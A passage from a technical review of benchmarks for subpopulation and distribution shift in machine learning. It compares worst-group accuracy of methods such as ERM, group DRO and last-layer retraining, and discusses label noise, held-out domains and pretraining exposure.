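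The table shows the measured shift in eight of the datasets. "Correlation" is the normalised mutual information from the first section, and "evenness" is the normalised entropy. The three columns on the right give worst-group accuracy in percent, without group labels for either training or choosing settings.

| Dataset | Correlation | Evenness of attribute | Evenness of label | ERM | Group DRO | DFR |
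|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 69.1 | 73.1 | 89.0 |
| MetaShift | 0.13 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 82.1 | 83.1 | 81.4 |
| CelebA | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 57.6 | 68.3 | 73.7 |
| MultiNLI | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.99 | 66.4 | 64.1 | 63.8 |
| CivilComments | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 63.2 | 61.5 | 64.4 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 68.6 | 67.4 | 67.1 |
| CheXpert | below 0.001 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 41.7 | 74.7 | 75.8 |
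| Living-17 | – | – | 1.00 | 27.7 | 31.1 | 26.3 |

The measures don't always clearly identify which type of shift a dataset has. Sagawa and colleagues used MultiNLI as an example of spurious correlation, because sentence pairs containing words like "never" are often contradictions. Yang and colleagues classify it as attribute imbalance. Only about 7% of the pairs contain a negation word, so the correlation is low when averaged over all pairs, even though these words are a strong cue where they occur. The measures also use only the annotations, but as Yang and colleagues point out, an attribute can do harm only if the model can recognise it in the input.

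### Which shifts the methods improved

Without group labels, methods designed for groups treat each class as a group. Group DRO minimises the loss on the worst class, for example "blond", without using gender. Even so, existing methods gave fairly consistent gains over ERM on datasets dominated by spurious correlation or class imbalance. They gave little improvement under attribute imbalance and none overall under attribute generalisation.

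CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR are useful to compare because they share a task and attributes. In both, the model predicts whether an X-ray shows any disease, and the groups combine this label with race and gender. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 74.7% on CheXpert but lowered it from 68.6% to 67.4% on MIMIC-CXR, where only one method beat ERM, by 0.1 points.

The difference probably comes from how balanced the labels are. About 90% of CheXpert's images have the more common label, compared with about 60% in MIMIC-CXR. A standard model trained on CheXpert can do well on average while misclassifying many images with the rare label, and balancing the labels corrects this. MIMIC-CXR has little imbalance to correct. Knowing that a split uses race and gender on chest X-rays is therefore not enough to predict whether a method will help.

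The results for attribute generalisation are noisier than the paper's clear conclusion suggests. On Living-17, the best method had a worst-group accuracy of 33.1%, 5.4 points above ERM. But the worst group is a single superclass with about 100 test images, so each score has a standard error of about 4.6 points. Worst-group scores are even less reliable on NICO++, a set of objects photographed in surroundings such as grass and water. One method scored exactly 33.3% in all three runs, which is impossible with the intended 50 test images per group, so the worst group probably contains far fewer.

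To see where the gains come from, Yang and colleagues balanced the labels either while training the earlier layers or while training the last one. These are the improvements over ERM, in percent, averaged over the datasets of each type:

| What they balanced | Spurious correlation | Attribute imbalance | Class imbalance | Attribute generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier layers | −0.3 | +1.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
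| Last layer | +8.1 | 0.0 | +11.9 | −0.4 |

For spurious correlation and class imbalance, ordinary training seems to learn good enough features but combine them badly in the last layer. For attribute imbalance, the small gain comes from better features. Neither better features nor a retrained last layer helps with new attribute values. Retraining the last layer did help in the BREEDS experiments, but there the layer was trained on photographs of the new subclasses.

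To, Wilson and colleagues (2025) try to get around this limit in *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* by using many classifiers instead of one. They keep the features fixed and represent each label by several points in feature space. Each classifier assigns an image to the label with the nearest point, and a penalty stops the points for one label from resembling each other. So if one classifier relies on the background, another may rely on the shape. They tested this on nine of the twelve datasets and report that it often beats earlier methods, including under attribute imbalance and attribute generalisation.

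Pretraining can also matter more than the training method, but not on every dataset. Yang and colleagues trained a vision transformer with ERM from three sets of pretrained weights. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 49.4% after pretraining on 1.2 million images, 69.9% after 14 million, and 82.7% after 3.6 billion Instagram pictures. The corresponding accuracies on CheXpert were 40.4%, 47.5% and 52.5%, presumably because a network learns less about X-rays than about birds and backgrounds from Instagram pictures. Even the best CheXpert result is far below the 75.8% from rebalancing the last layer of a smaller network.

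### What group labels are worth

Group labels can help in training models, in choosing among trained models, or both. Yang and colleagues found that *worst-class accuracy*, the accuracy on the label where the model does worst, can be used to choose models without group labels. On CelebA, this is the lower of the accuracies for blond and non-blond people, so it requires no information about gender. Choosing models by worst-class accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy lowered performance by less than 2 points on average.

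Choosing models by overall accuracy was much more harmful. The table shows the worst-group accuracy lost under each criterion compared with the best possible choice, which an oracle makes by looking at the test results:

| Dataset | Chosen by worst-class accuracy | Chosen by overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.4 | 30.9 |
| CelebA | 5.0 | 18.6 |
| MetaShift | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Average of all twelve | 2.4 | 10.2 |

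MetaShift has nearly equal numbers of cats and dogs, so overall accuracy and worst-class accuracy mostly favour the same models. On CheXpert, a model that always predicts the common label gets about 90% overall accuracy but zero worst-class accuracy, because it misclassifies every example with the other label.

Group labels are harder to replace in training. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 89.0% with gender labels and 68.3% without. On CivilComments it was 70.6% with group labels and 61.5% without, which is lower than ERM's. The scores with group labels are somewhat inflated because Yang and colleagues used the test results to choose those models.

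The results of the WILDS comparison are similar. Group DRO, which had group labels, raised worst-group accuracy on CivilComments from 56.0% to 70.0%. On most of the other nine datasets, no method beat ERM, and some did much worse. For animals photographed by new camera traps, ERM scored 31.0 and group DRO 23.9. For Amazon reviewers, the 10th-percentile scores were 53.8% for ERM and 53.3% for group DRO, a difference of less than one review per person. Nearly all of these nine datasets involve new domains, so the lack of improvement is consistent with the weak results for attribute generalisation.

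Across datasets, Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision on their worst label and less reliable confidence estimates, neither of which worst-group accuracy measures. On CelebA, 76.4% of the faces that ERM classifies as blond are labelled blond, compared with 61.5% for group DRO. In a medical application, a similar drop in precision would mean more false alarms for each case found.

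### Several shifts at once

These comparisons vary one attribute at a time, but a model deployed in a new country may face new cameras, people and habits all at once. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* uses richly annotated datasets to build such combined shifts. With CelebA, it uses gender as the label and hair colour (black or other), smiling and hair style (straight or other) as attributes. A training set could correlate black hair with being male and also exclude all smiling faces. The test set contains every combination of attributes equally often.

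Applying each of the three constructions (spurious correlation, rare values and held-out values) to each of the three attributes gives nine single shifts. Combining two different constructions on two different attributes gives another 18, and combining all three, each on a different attribute, gives another six, for 33 in total per dataset. The study does this for three collections of simple objects, a set of clothing photographs and CelebA, and compares 26 algorithms on the resulting 165 pairs of source and target.

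Some datasets lack the annotations needed to control the shifts. The study therefore uses the existing splits of three more datasets (camera-trap photographs, satellite images and tissue slides), which contain several shifts in unknown proportions. It proposes using learned attributes and image generators to extend the method.

Even CelebA has too few photographs for many combinations of attributes. Four yes-or-no columns, including the label, divide the data into 16 groups, but ten columns divide it into 1,024. The 19,962 test images would then average fewer than 20 per group, and many rare combinations would have none.

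Combined shifts were harder than single ones on average, but their effects weren't additive. Spurious correlation was the hardest single shift, followed by held-out values and then rare values. Adding either of the other two to a spurious correlation barely reduced performance further. Spurious correlation alone was also harder than rare and held-out values together. A plausible reason is that a model that recognises men by their black hair makes little use of the rest of the face, so smiles absent from its training data hardly affect it.

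This ranking depends on how strong each shift is. In the study, only 1% of the training examples contradict the spurious correlation. In MetaShift's milder series, raising the share of such examples from 1% to 6% increased ERM's worst-group accuracy by 14 points, so a weaker correlation could well rank below a held-out value. The held-out shifts in CelebA are also unusual because each attribute has only two values. Holding out one leaves a single value in training, while Wiles and colleagues require at least two.

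The table compares some of the methods by average accuracy in percent. "Controlled" covers the 165 constructed pairs, and "existing" covers the other three datasets. All methods except the vision transformer use the small network ResNet-18.

| Method | Controlled, from scratch | Controlled, pretrained | Existing, from scratch | Existing, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet-18 | 62.4 | 81.5 | 53.9 | 61.6 |
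| Plain vision transformer | 49.6 | 78.5 | 50.6 | 70.9 |
| RandAugment | 71.5 | 85.3 | 51.9 | 68.3 |
| AutoAugment | 69.7 | 85.9 | 52.2 | 70.3 |
| L2D | 66.4 | 82.6 | 52.7 | 68.2 |
| Group DRO | 63.3 | 81.2 | 48.2 | 64.4 |
| IRM | 59.8 | 80.3 | 39.5 | 57.9 |

Pretraining adds 19 points to the plain ResNet-18 on the controlled pairs, more than any training method does. The next best methods are RandAugment and AutoAugment, which distort the training images with simple operations such as rotations and colour changes. L2D learns its distortions instead. IRM, which looks for features whose relation to the label is stable across domains, does worse than plain training in every column. On the existing splits, however, all four augmentation methods in the study score below plain ResNet-18 when training starts from scratch.

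The study also tested vision-language models without further training. They averaged 82.3% on the controlled datasets but only 32.2% on the other three. The models ranged from CLIP to GPT-4o, so their scores are a poor guide to the models of 2026. But the gap still illustrates a general problem, because pretrained models easily recognise simple shapes and the gender of people in celebrity photographs, whatever the split.

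According to the study, a method that helps against one type of shift tends to help against the others, whereas Yang and colleagues found gains only on certain types. One likely reason is that the two comparisons favour different kinds of method. Simple distortions improved ResNet-18 even when source and target had the same distribution, so they seem to make the model better in general, which helps on most targets. Rebalancing mainly moves the boundary between labels, which helps only when that boundary is in the wrong place for a group.

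### Predicting target accuracy without labels

Instead of training on every possible split, a company might estimate how well its existing model works on new, unlabelled data. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods for doing this on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. It measured success by rank correlation, which is 1 if a method ranks the models correctly, 0 if its ranking is unrelated to the true one, and −1 if it reverses the order.

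Nine of the ten methods had a correlation above 0.7 on CIFAR-10-C, a set of artificially blurred and distorted photographs, but the methods mostly failed on subpopulation shifts. When the target was only the worst group, the average correlation was 0.06 on Waterbirds, 0.04 on CelebA and −0.25 on CheXpert.

Yu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence is responsible. A model that associates blond hair with women classifies blond men as non-blond with high confidence, so a method that relies on confidence overestimates the model's accuracy. To check this, they applied five of the methods to PACS, a dataset of seven kinds of object pictured in four styles, testing one kind of object at a time. This test had no strong spurious correlation, and the average correlations were between 0.64 and 0.79. The same five methods average 0.28 on CelebA.

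Another, simpler cause of the failure is how one method, COT, estimates accuracy. It compares the labels a model predicts on the target with the true labels in the validation data. The CelebA target consists of the 180 blond men. A perfect model predicts "blond" for all of them, but only about 15% of the people in the original data are blond, so COT estimates a very low accuracy for it. A model that classifies most of the men as non-blond gets a higher estimate. This explains why COT's correlation on CelebA is −0.92, almost a perfect reversal. The same problem would occur with any target that contains only one label, whether or not there is a spurious correlation. The PACS check did not include COT.

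CheXpert also doesn't fit the explanation well, because it has the worst results of the 29 datasets even though race and gender are almost unrelated to its label. Its label imbalance is a more likely source of misplaced confidence. By contrast, two of the ten methods reached correlations of at least 0.75 on both the Amazon reviewer split and CivilComments, where the target was the whole test set. An estimate can therefore be useful for the average user but misleading for the group that fares worst.

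### How many examples each group needs

*Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* examines whether it is necessary to collect data until all groups are equally large, which is the obvious remedy when a model does badly on one group. With two labels and one yes-or-no attribute, three numbers describe the training mix. In CelebA these would be the share of people who are blond, the share of blond people who are women, and the share of non-blond people who are men. When the groups are fully balanced, all three are one half.

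The paper analyses a linear classifier whose features follow normal distributions. Let m₁ and m₂ measure how clearly the features separate the two labels and the two attribute values. Let τ be the weight the classifier gives the attribute relative to the core features, and b its general leaning towards one label. The accuracy on a group is then

Φ((m₁ ± τm₂ ± b) / √(m₁ + τ²m₂)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The sign of τ is positive for groups whose attribute usually goes with their label, and the sign of b is positive for the label the classifier leans towards.

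With balanced data, τ and b are zero, so every group has an accuracy of Φ(√2) = 92.1% when m₁ = m₂ = 2. The paper computed the average accuracy over the groups for 117,649 mixes and found that a tenth of them reach at least 91.8%. Many unbalanced mixes therefore have almost the same average accuracy as the balanced one.

But they can be noticeably worse for the weakest group. If a slight skew leads the classifier to use the attribute with τ = 0.1, accuracy rises to 93.9% in two groups and falls to 89.7% in the other two. The average drops by only 0.3 points, but worst-group accuracy drops by 2.4 points. Near the balanced mix, gains in some groups offset most of the losses in others, so the average is not a sensitive measure of accuracy in the weakest group.

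The same formulas give the change to the mix that would raise average group accuracy fastest, which is not always a step towards balance. The paper tested the idea with 343 mixes for each of four datasets, including subsets of CelebA and CivilComments. Unbalanced mixes were again among the best. From three unbalanced starting points, adding and removing data in the calculated direction improved accuracy faster than moving straight towards balance. The theory predicted a large advantage at these starting points, so the results don't show how large the advantage usually is.

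The paper also used the calculated mix as a target for resampling a variant of Waterbirds. Repeating images from small groups until all groups were the same size gave a worst-group accuracy of 36.6%, and repeating them to reach the calculated mix gave 54.1%. The results for discarding images from large groups contain an error. With groups of equal size, the paper reports a worst-group accuracy of 83.7% and an average over groups of 77.7%, but the worst group's accuracy can't be higher than the average.

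The method is attractive when the annotation budget is fixed, because examples of a rare group can be expensive. However, it requires an estimate of how easily the model recognises the label and the attribute. The main analysis covers only one attribute besides the label, and the calculations grow quickly with each additional attribute.

### From one attribute to another

Results on one attribute are most useful for predicting results on another when the label frequencies and the correlation between attribute and label are similar in the two cases. A researcher can compute both before training anything. If one label is rare, as in CheXpert, balancing the labels will probably help. If the labels are even and the correlation is close to zero, as in MIMIC-CXR, the methods tested so far probably won't help. Neither measure helps predict performance on attribute values missing from the training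 data, and good results on values seen in training are only weak evidence of it.

Reducing a model's reliance on one spurious attribute can increase its reliance on another. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work that found this effect, but they consider only one attribute per dataset themselves.

Rebalancing can cause this through the data alone. Suppose 40% of CelebA's blond men stand under bright stage lights, compared with 10% of everyone else. Blond men are 1,387 of the 24,267 blond people in the training set, so about 12% of all blond people are under stage lights, close to the 10% among non-blond people. If the researcher gives blond men and blond women equal weight, the share among blond people rises to (40% + 10%) / 2 = 25%, while it stays at 10% among non-blond people. Stage lights have become a useful cue for blond hair, and the model may start to use them.

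Worst-group accuracy for hair colour and gender would not reveal the new problem, and might improve because of it. To find the problem, a researcher would have to compare accuracy on images with and without stage lights, which CelebA doesn't annotate. For attributes that CelebA does annotate, such as smiling or wearing a hat, researchers could make this comparison without any new training and include it with every published result.

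## What annotations made for other purposes leave out

CelebA has no column for stage lighting, so a researcher who suspects that a model relies on it has to label the photographs first. Most datasets have gaps like this, because the people who chose their columns had other uses in mind. A calculation can fix some of the resulting problems, but others require new data.

### Attributes that move together

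Splitting a dataset by one attribute usually changes others too. In an invented example, a researcher trains a model to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from hospital A, then tests it on 1,000 new X-rays from A and 1,000 from hospital B. Both hospitals use fixed and portable machines, and the portable ones take poorer images.

| | Fixed machine | Portable machine | All X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, images | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
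| Hospital A, accuracy | 90% | 70% | 88% |
| Hospital B, images | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Hospital B, accuracy | 88% | 68% | 74% |

Accuracy is 14 points lower at B, but only 2 points lower within each type of machine, so the other 12 points come from B's heavier use of portable machines.

Reweighting removes the effect of the machines by giving each fixed-machine image from B a weight of 3 (0.9 / 0.3) and each portable one a weight of 1/7 (0.1 / 0.7), so that B has the same mix as A. B's accuracy is then 0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 68% = 86%. Matching does the same by discarding images. The researcher keeps all 300 fixed-machine images from B and a random 33 of the portable ones, a ratio of about nine to one, as at A.

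Both methods reduce precision. Matching keeps only a third of B's images. Reweighting keeps them all, but 300 images carry 90% of the weight, and the standard error of B's accuracy rises from 1.4 to 1.7 points. The difference between the hospitals has a standard error of about 2 points, so the remaining gap of 2 points could be due to chance. To reduce that standard error to 1 point for a single type of machine, at an accuracy of about 90%, the researcher would need about 1,800 X-rays from that type at each hospital.

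If only ten of B's images came from fixed machines, those ten would determine 90% of the reweighted result, and its standard error would be about 9 points. If there were none, neither method would work, and the researcher could only compare the portable images or collect more data.

The corrected gap can also depend on the chosen mix. If B did as well as A on fixed-machine images but 10 points worse on portable ones, the gap would be 1 point with A's mix and 7 points with B's. In that case, it is better to report results for each machine type separately.

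These corrections apply only to the test set. If A's training data also had few portable X-rays, the low accuracy on them could come from poor picture quality or from too few training examples. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* also controls the training set, keeping every chosen attribute uniform except the ones it shifts. This left too few examples to use some attributes in CelebA and in its clothing photographs. When it compared different numbers of simultaneous shifts using datasets of equal size, it had to rely mainly on CelebA and a collection of simple drawn shapes.

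Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust Is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, use existing annotations to set the strength of a shift. One of their datasets contains tissue slides from several hospitals, with or without tumours. They select training slides so that the correlation between hospital and label is 0, 0.5 or 1. At 1, each hospital supplies only slides with tumours or only slides without them. An ordinary supervised network was 81.5% accurate on the target data at a correlation of 0.5 and 73.4% accurate at 1, although the standard deviations were 5 and 6 points. Shi and colleagues point out that some shift remains even at a correlation of 0, because the source and target data also differ in other ways.

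Selecting examples like this can distort the comparison. When the correlation in Shi and colleagues' satellite images rose from 0.5 to 1, target accuracy fell from 32.3% to 25.7%. Source accuracy fell even more, from 57.4% to 38.0%, which they attribute to the subsampling. The gap between the two therefore shrank from 25.1 to 12.3 points, which makes the stronger shift look less harmful. Keeping the training set the same size at every correlation would avoid at least part of this problem.

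Isolating one attribute can also hide a drop in accuracy that appears only in combination with another. Koh and colleagues trained a model to recognise land use in satellite images. On new images from the training years, its accuracy was 57.4% in its worst region. On images from later years, it scored 55.3% in the Americas but 32.8% in Africa. A test that held the year fixed would have missed this regional gap. Matching therefore helps researchers find out why accuracy drops, but to predict accuracy in use, they should let everything vary that will vary in practice.

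### Wrong labels and wrong attributes

Suppose there are two possible labels, 20% of a group's test examples carry the wrong one, and the model recognises the true class 90% of the time. On the mislabelled examples, a correct prediction counts as an error, so the model scores only 10%. Its measured accuracy is

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%.

Even a perfect model would score only 80%. If *e* is the share of wrong labels and *a* the true accuracy, then

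measured accuracy = (1 − e)a + e(1 − a),

and therefore

a = (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e).

A researcher can estimate *e* by checking a few hundred labels by hand, then use the formula to recover the true accuracy of 90% from the measured 74%. The formula assumes that the label errors are unrelated to the model's own errors, which is doubtful when the same cases are ambiguous to both people and models. If the model were right on only half of the mislabelled examples, its measured accuracy would be 82%, and the formula would give an impossible true accuracy of 103%.

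Wrong labels also make models look more alike. With 20% wrong labels, two models with true accuracies of 90% and 80% would score 74% and 68%, so a difference of 10 points would shrink to 6.

In a shift test, the label error rates of both source and target matter. If 5% of the source labels and 20% of the target labels were wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 90% on both would score 86% and 74%, an apparent loss of 12 points even though the shift did no harm. The camera-trap photographs in WILDS have noisy labels because some ecologists label every frame in a burst with the same species, including frames with no visible animal, while others label each frame separately. Randomly assigning cameras to source and target should make this noise about equal in both, but random assignment can't balance the noise in a split with only one hospital on each side.

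When the attribute is wrong rather than the label, the prediction is still scored correctly, but the example counts towards the wrong group. Suppose a model is right on 60% of a minority group and 95% of everyone else, and a fifth of the examples listed in the minority group belong elsewhere. The group's measured accuracy is then 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 95% = 67%, which is 7 points too high. Wrong attributes tend to make the worst group's score too high in this way. CelebA has such errors, but it also has wrong labels, which usually make a group's score too low, so its worst-group scores may be off in either direction.

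Attribute errors also interfere with training methods that balance groups. Stromberg and colleagues analyse a case with two equally common labels and two attribute values, in which each of two minority groups makes up a share π of the data and each of two majority groups a share ½ − π. If annotators flip the attribute with probability *p*, the share of examples listed in a minority group is

(1 − p)π + p(½ − π).

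For π = 2% and p = 10%, this is 1.8% + 4.8% = 6.6%, so only about 27% of the examples listed in the minority group belong there. If a researcher makes the four listed groups equally large to raise the true minority group to 25% of the data, its share reaches only about 7%.

Stromberg and colleagues prove that worst-group accuracy is the same whether one discards majority examples or gives minority examples more weight, under some assumptions about the features, such as the same symmetric spread in every group. As the noise in the annotations grows, this accuracy falls steadily towards that of ERM and reaches it at p = 50%, where the annotations contain no information.

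They then flipped up to 20% of the attribute annotations in real datasets and retrained only the last layer of each network. On CelebA, methods that use the annotations lost much of their advantage. On MultiNLI, ordinary retraining was competitive with the best of these methods at 10% noise. On Waterbirds, the noise had little effect because the images used for retraining were already balanced by background. This follows from the formula, since a group that makes up 25% of the data keeps its listed share at any noise level.

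The method they propose does not use the attribute annotations. They first train a linear classifier with a penalty strong enough to remove most features, hoping that the remaining ones are spurious. They then treat the examples this classifier gets wrong as the minority and give them more weight in a second round of training. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 83.5%, but only 68.4% when the first-round penalty shrank the features' weights without removing them.

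The method still needs a small set with correct group annotations to choose its settings. The experiments also flip attributes at random, whereas real annotators probably make most of their errors on ambiguous cases. Wrong labels could be a bigger problem than wrong attributes. If an annotator wrongly labels a blond woman "non-blond", the first classifier will probably still predict "blond", because both her hair and her gender make that more likely. The method then treats her as part of the minority and gives the wrong label extra weight. Stromberg and colleagues leave label noise to future work and cite evidence that even a little of it can seriously harm similar two-step methods. The safest remedy is to have people recheck the smallest groups.

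### One held-out domain is one sample

Even with perfect annotations, a split with a single target domain gives only one measurement of how accuracy changes between domains. Koh and colleagues encountered this problem with data from the ENCODE-DREAM challenge, a public competition to predict where certain gene-regulating proteins bind to DNA. Different cell types share the same DNA sequence, but a protein may bind in different places in each. The model therefore receives a stretch of DNA and measurements of how accessible each part is in the given cell type. For each segment of 200 base pairs, it predicts whether the protein binds. Fewer than 1% of segments are bound, so the score is average precision, which is high if the model ranks the bound segments near the top.

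The challenge uses liver as the target. For a protein called MAX, average precision fell from 68.3 on the training cell types to 45.0 on liver. But liver was the only tissue taken directly from a human donor, while the other cell types had been growing in laboratories for many generations. Koh and colleagues therefore also let each of the eight cell types take a turn as the target:

| Held-out cell type | Score on training types | Score on held-out type | Score after training on that type |
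|---|---|---|---|
| Liver | 68.4 | 38.5 | 57.6 |
| GM12878 | 69.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| H1-hESC | 63.9 | 61.7 | 64.1 |
| A549 | 66.6 | 65.0 | 67.5 |
| HeLa-S3 | 64.8 | 64.0 | 66.4 |
| K562 | 59.2 | 63.6 | 75.9 |
| HCT116 | 64.9 | 69.4 | 74.5 |
| HepG2 | 62.1 | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Average | 64.9 | 59.6 | 65.4 |

The average drop is 5.3 points, less than a quarter of the drop in the original split. On three of the eight cell types, the model did better than on the types it was trained on. The drops vary so much that their average has a standard error of about 4.8 points, so the data are compatible with no average drop. The standard error is only a rough estimate because the eight models share most of their training data.

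Testing on more DNA from the same liver would make the liver score more precise but give no information about other cell types. The sample size for the average drop is eight. With this much variation, reducing the standard error to 3 points would take about 20 cell types.

Comparing the last two columns separates the harm of the shift from the intrinsic difficulty of each cell type. On GM12878, the score drops by 22.9 points, but training on GM12878 would recover only 2.9 of them. On K562, the score rises by 4.4 points, and training on K562 would have added another 12.3. These figures may underestimate the harm of the shift, because each comparison model trained on one cell type and the other models trained on six.

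Even the choice of validation cell type affected the score on liver, which was 45.0 with HepG2 and 38.5 with A549. In the original split, validation and liver scores tended to move in opposite directions, so choosing a model by its validation score would have favoured models that did worse on liver.

The New York/California and California/Puerto Rico splits also test only one pair of domains each. Rotating the held-out domain is the best remedy if at least a few domains have labels, and papers should then report every domain's score as well as the average.

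### Splits selected because they do harm

Selecting splits by their results can make shifts look more harmful than they are. Keeping only the cell types with a drop of more than 20 points would leave liver and GM12878, and would raise the reported average drop from 5.3 points to 26.4.

Koh and colleagues selected the WILDS splits in a similar way. They required a substantial drop in performance, so the gaps in WILDS don't show how often shifts do harm. They also required each split to resemble a real use of the model and to have some prospect of a solution, such as training data from several domains. Requiring a drop makes sense for a benchmark meant to improve training methods, because without one there is nothing to improve.

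Koh and colleagues also described splits that they left out, not always because the drop in performance was small. The drop was large on the ENCODE liver split, but they were reluctant to draw conclusions from one unusual tissue. For a second protein, JUND, models trained and tested on a single cell type averaged 62.4, while models trained and tested on a mixture averaged 54.1. They concluded that either the model or its inputs could not capture the differences between cell types. If so, a more robust training method would be unlikely to help much.

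The accepted and rejected splits together are still not a random sample. Researchers tend to try attributes they expect to matter, and they can use only the data they can get. Koh and colleagues note that privacy laws often prevent researchers from sharing medical records and that education has few standard datasets, partly because of student privacy. To estimate how often shifts do harm, researchers would have to list the attributes in advance and publish the result for each one.

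Koh and colleagues assess three parts of the realism requirement separately. First, the data should be what a user of the model would have. Images from the newest scanners are realistic for a well-equipped hospital but perhaps not for a small clinic. Second, the task and the score should reflect what the user needs. Conservationists may want to know how many individual animals live in an area, and naming the species in each photograph only partly answers that. Average accuracy can also hide failures on rare species. Third, the difference between source and target should be one that could arise in practice. Koh and colleagues consider it unrealistic to train a pedestrian detector only on daytime photographs and test it at night, since any reasonable developer would collect photographs from both times.

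This last criterion also helps decide between holding out an attribute value and changing its proportion. New customers and new camera traps keep appearing, so holding some out is realistic. Demographic groups are more often rare in the training data than absent, so changing their proportions is usually the better test.

### Domains that a model saw in pretraining

A split controls only the training that the researcher carries out. Many models have already learnt from other data, which may include the held-out domain or even the test examples.

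Koh and colleagues dealt with this in a dataset for code completion, where a model predicts the next piece of a Python program. The domains are 8,421 code repositories, and the model had been pretrained on a collection that included some of them. The researchers put all of those in the training set, so every test repository was new to the model. Accuracy on the names of classes and methods was 75.4% for familiar repositories and 67.9% for new ones. Including repositories from pretraining in the test set might have narrowed this gap without the model generalising any better.

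This was possible because the pretraining collection was public. Koh and colleagues left an existing animal detector, MegaDetector, out of their baselines for the camera-trap photographs, partly because its training images are not public. Researchers face the same obstacle with any model whose developer does not publish its training data.

Test scores alone can't show whether a model has seen a dataset. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5 recognised gender in CelebA with 98.9% accuracy but scored at most 4.6% on the camera-trap photographs. CelebA has been public since 2015, so the model may have seen its images, but gender is also easy to recognise in most portraits. The study did not test for exposure. Nor does the low score prove that the camera-trap photographs were absent from pretraining, because a model may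 have seen an image without its label. Scores also depend on how the question is worded. Another model, InstructBLIP, scored 98.6% on CelebA with one general question and 70.5% with another.

Whether exposure invalidates a test depends on what the test is for. If a model saw polar bears in web data during pretraining, a high score on them is weak evidence of its accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of bear, but it still fairly predicts accuracy on new photographs of polar bears. Exposure to the test examples themselves is more serious, because new cases won't have been in the pretraining data. If a model remembers the answers to 30% of the test examples and gets 70% of the rest right, it scores 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 70% = 79%, which is 9 points above its accuracy on new cases. "Unseen domain" should therefore mean unseen in pretraining as well, or the paper should say that it refers only to later training.

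Training from scratch on the source avoids the problem, but the results may not apply to the pretrained models that people use. If the pretraining data are public, a researcher can remove the overlap. Otherwise, the best option is to test on examples created after pretraining ended, such as new reviews or photographs from a newly installed camera. A drop in performance on these examples could still come from a change in products or seasons, so the researcher should match them with older examples on the available attributes.

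### Cheap, real and repeatable

People who use these splits can reply that they take little work to build, use real data and can be repeated by other researchers. The case for real data is strong. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that withstood artificial distortions still failed on other datasets, and in which a method that improved robustness on a standard image dataset consistently reduced it on satellite images. But a split of real photographs can still be unrealistic, and Koh and colleagues list BREEDS among the benchmarks whose shifts may not arise in practice.

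Some of the remedies can also reuse existing data. Rotating the eight existing cell types required only more computing, whereas measuring where one protein binds in one cell type requires a separate laboratory experiment. Matching and reweighting need no new data either, as long as the relevant columns exist and enough examples remain. Filling in missing columns and correcting wrong annotations require human work, although checking a few hundred examples is often enough to find out how serious the problem is.

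Repeatability lets researchers compare methods on the same examples, but it also lets them gradually adapt their methods to those examples. Koh and colleagues ask developers to choose settings on separate validation domains and to use the test set only for final evaluation. They stress this for datasets with few test domains, such as their tissue slides, which have only one test hospital. ERM's accuracy there averaged 70.3%, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points between runs that differed only in their random starting point. If accuracy is roughly normally distributed, the best of ten such runs would average about 10 points above the mean. A developer who reported only that run would appear to have greatly improved the method without changing it.
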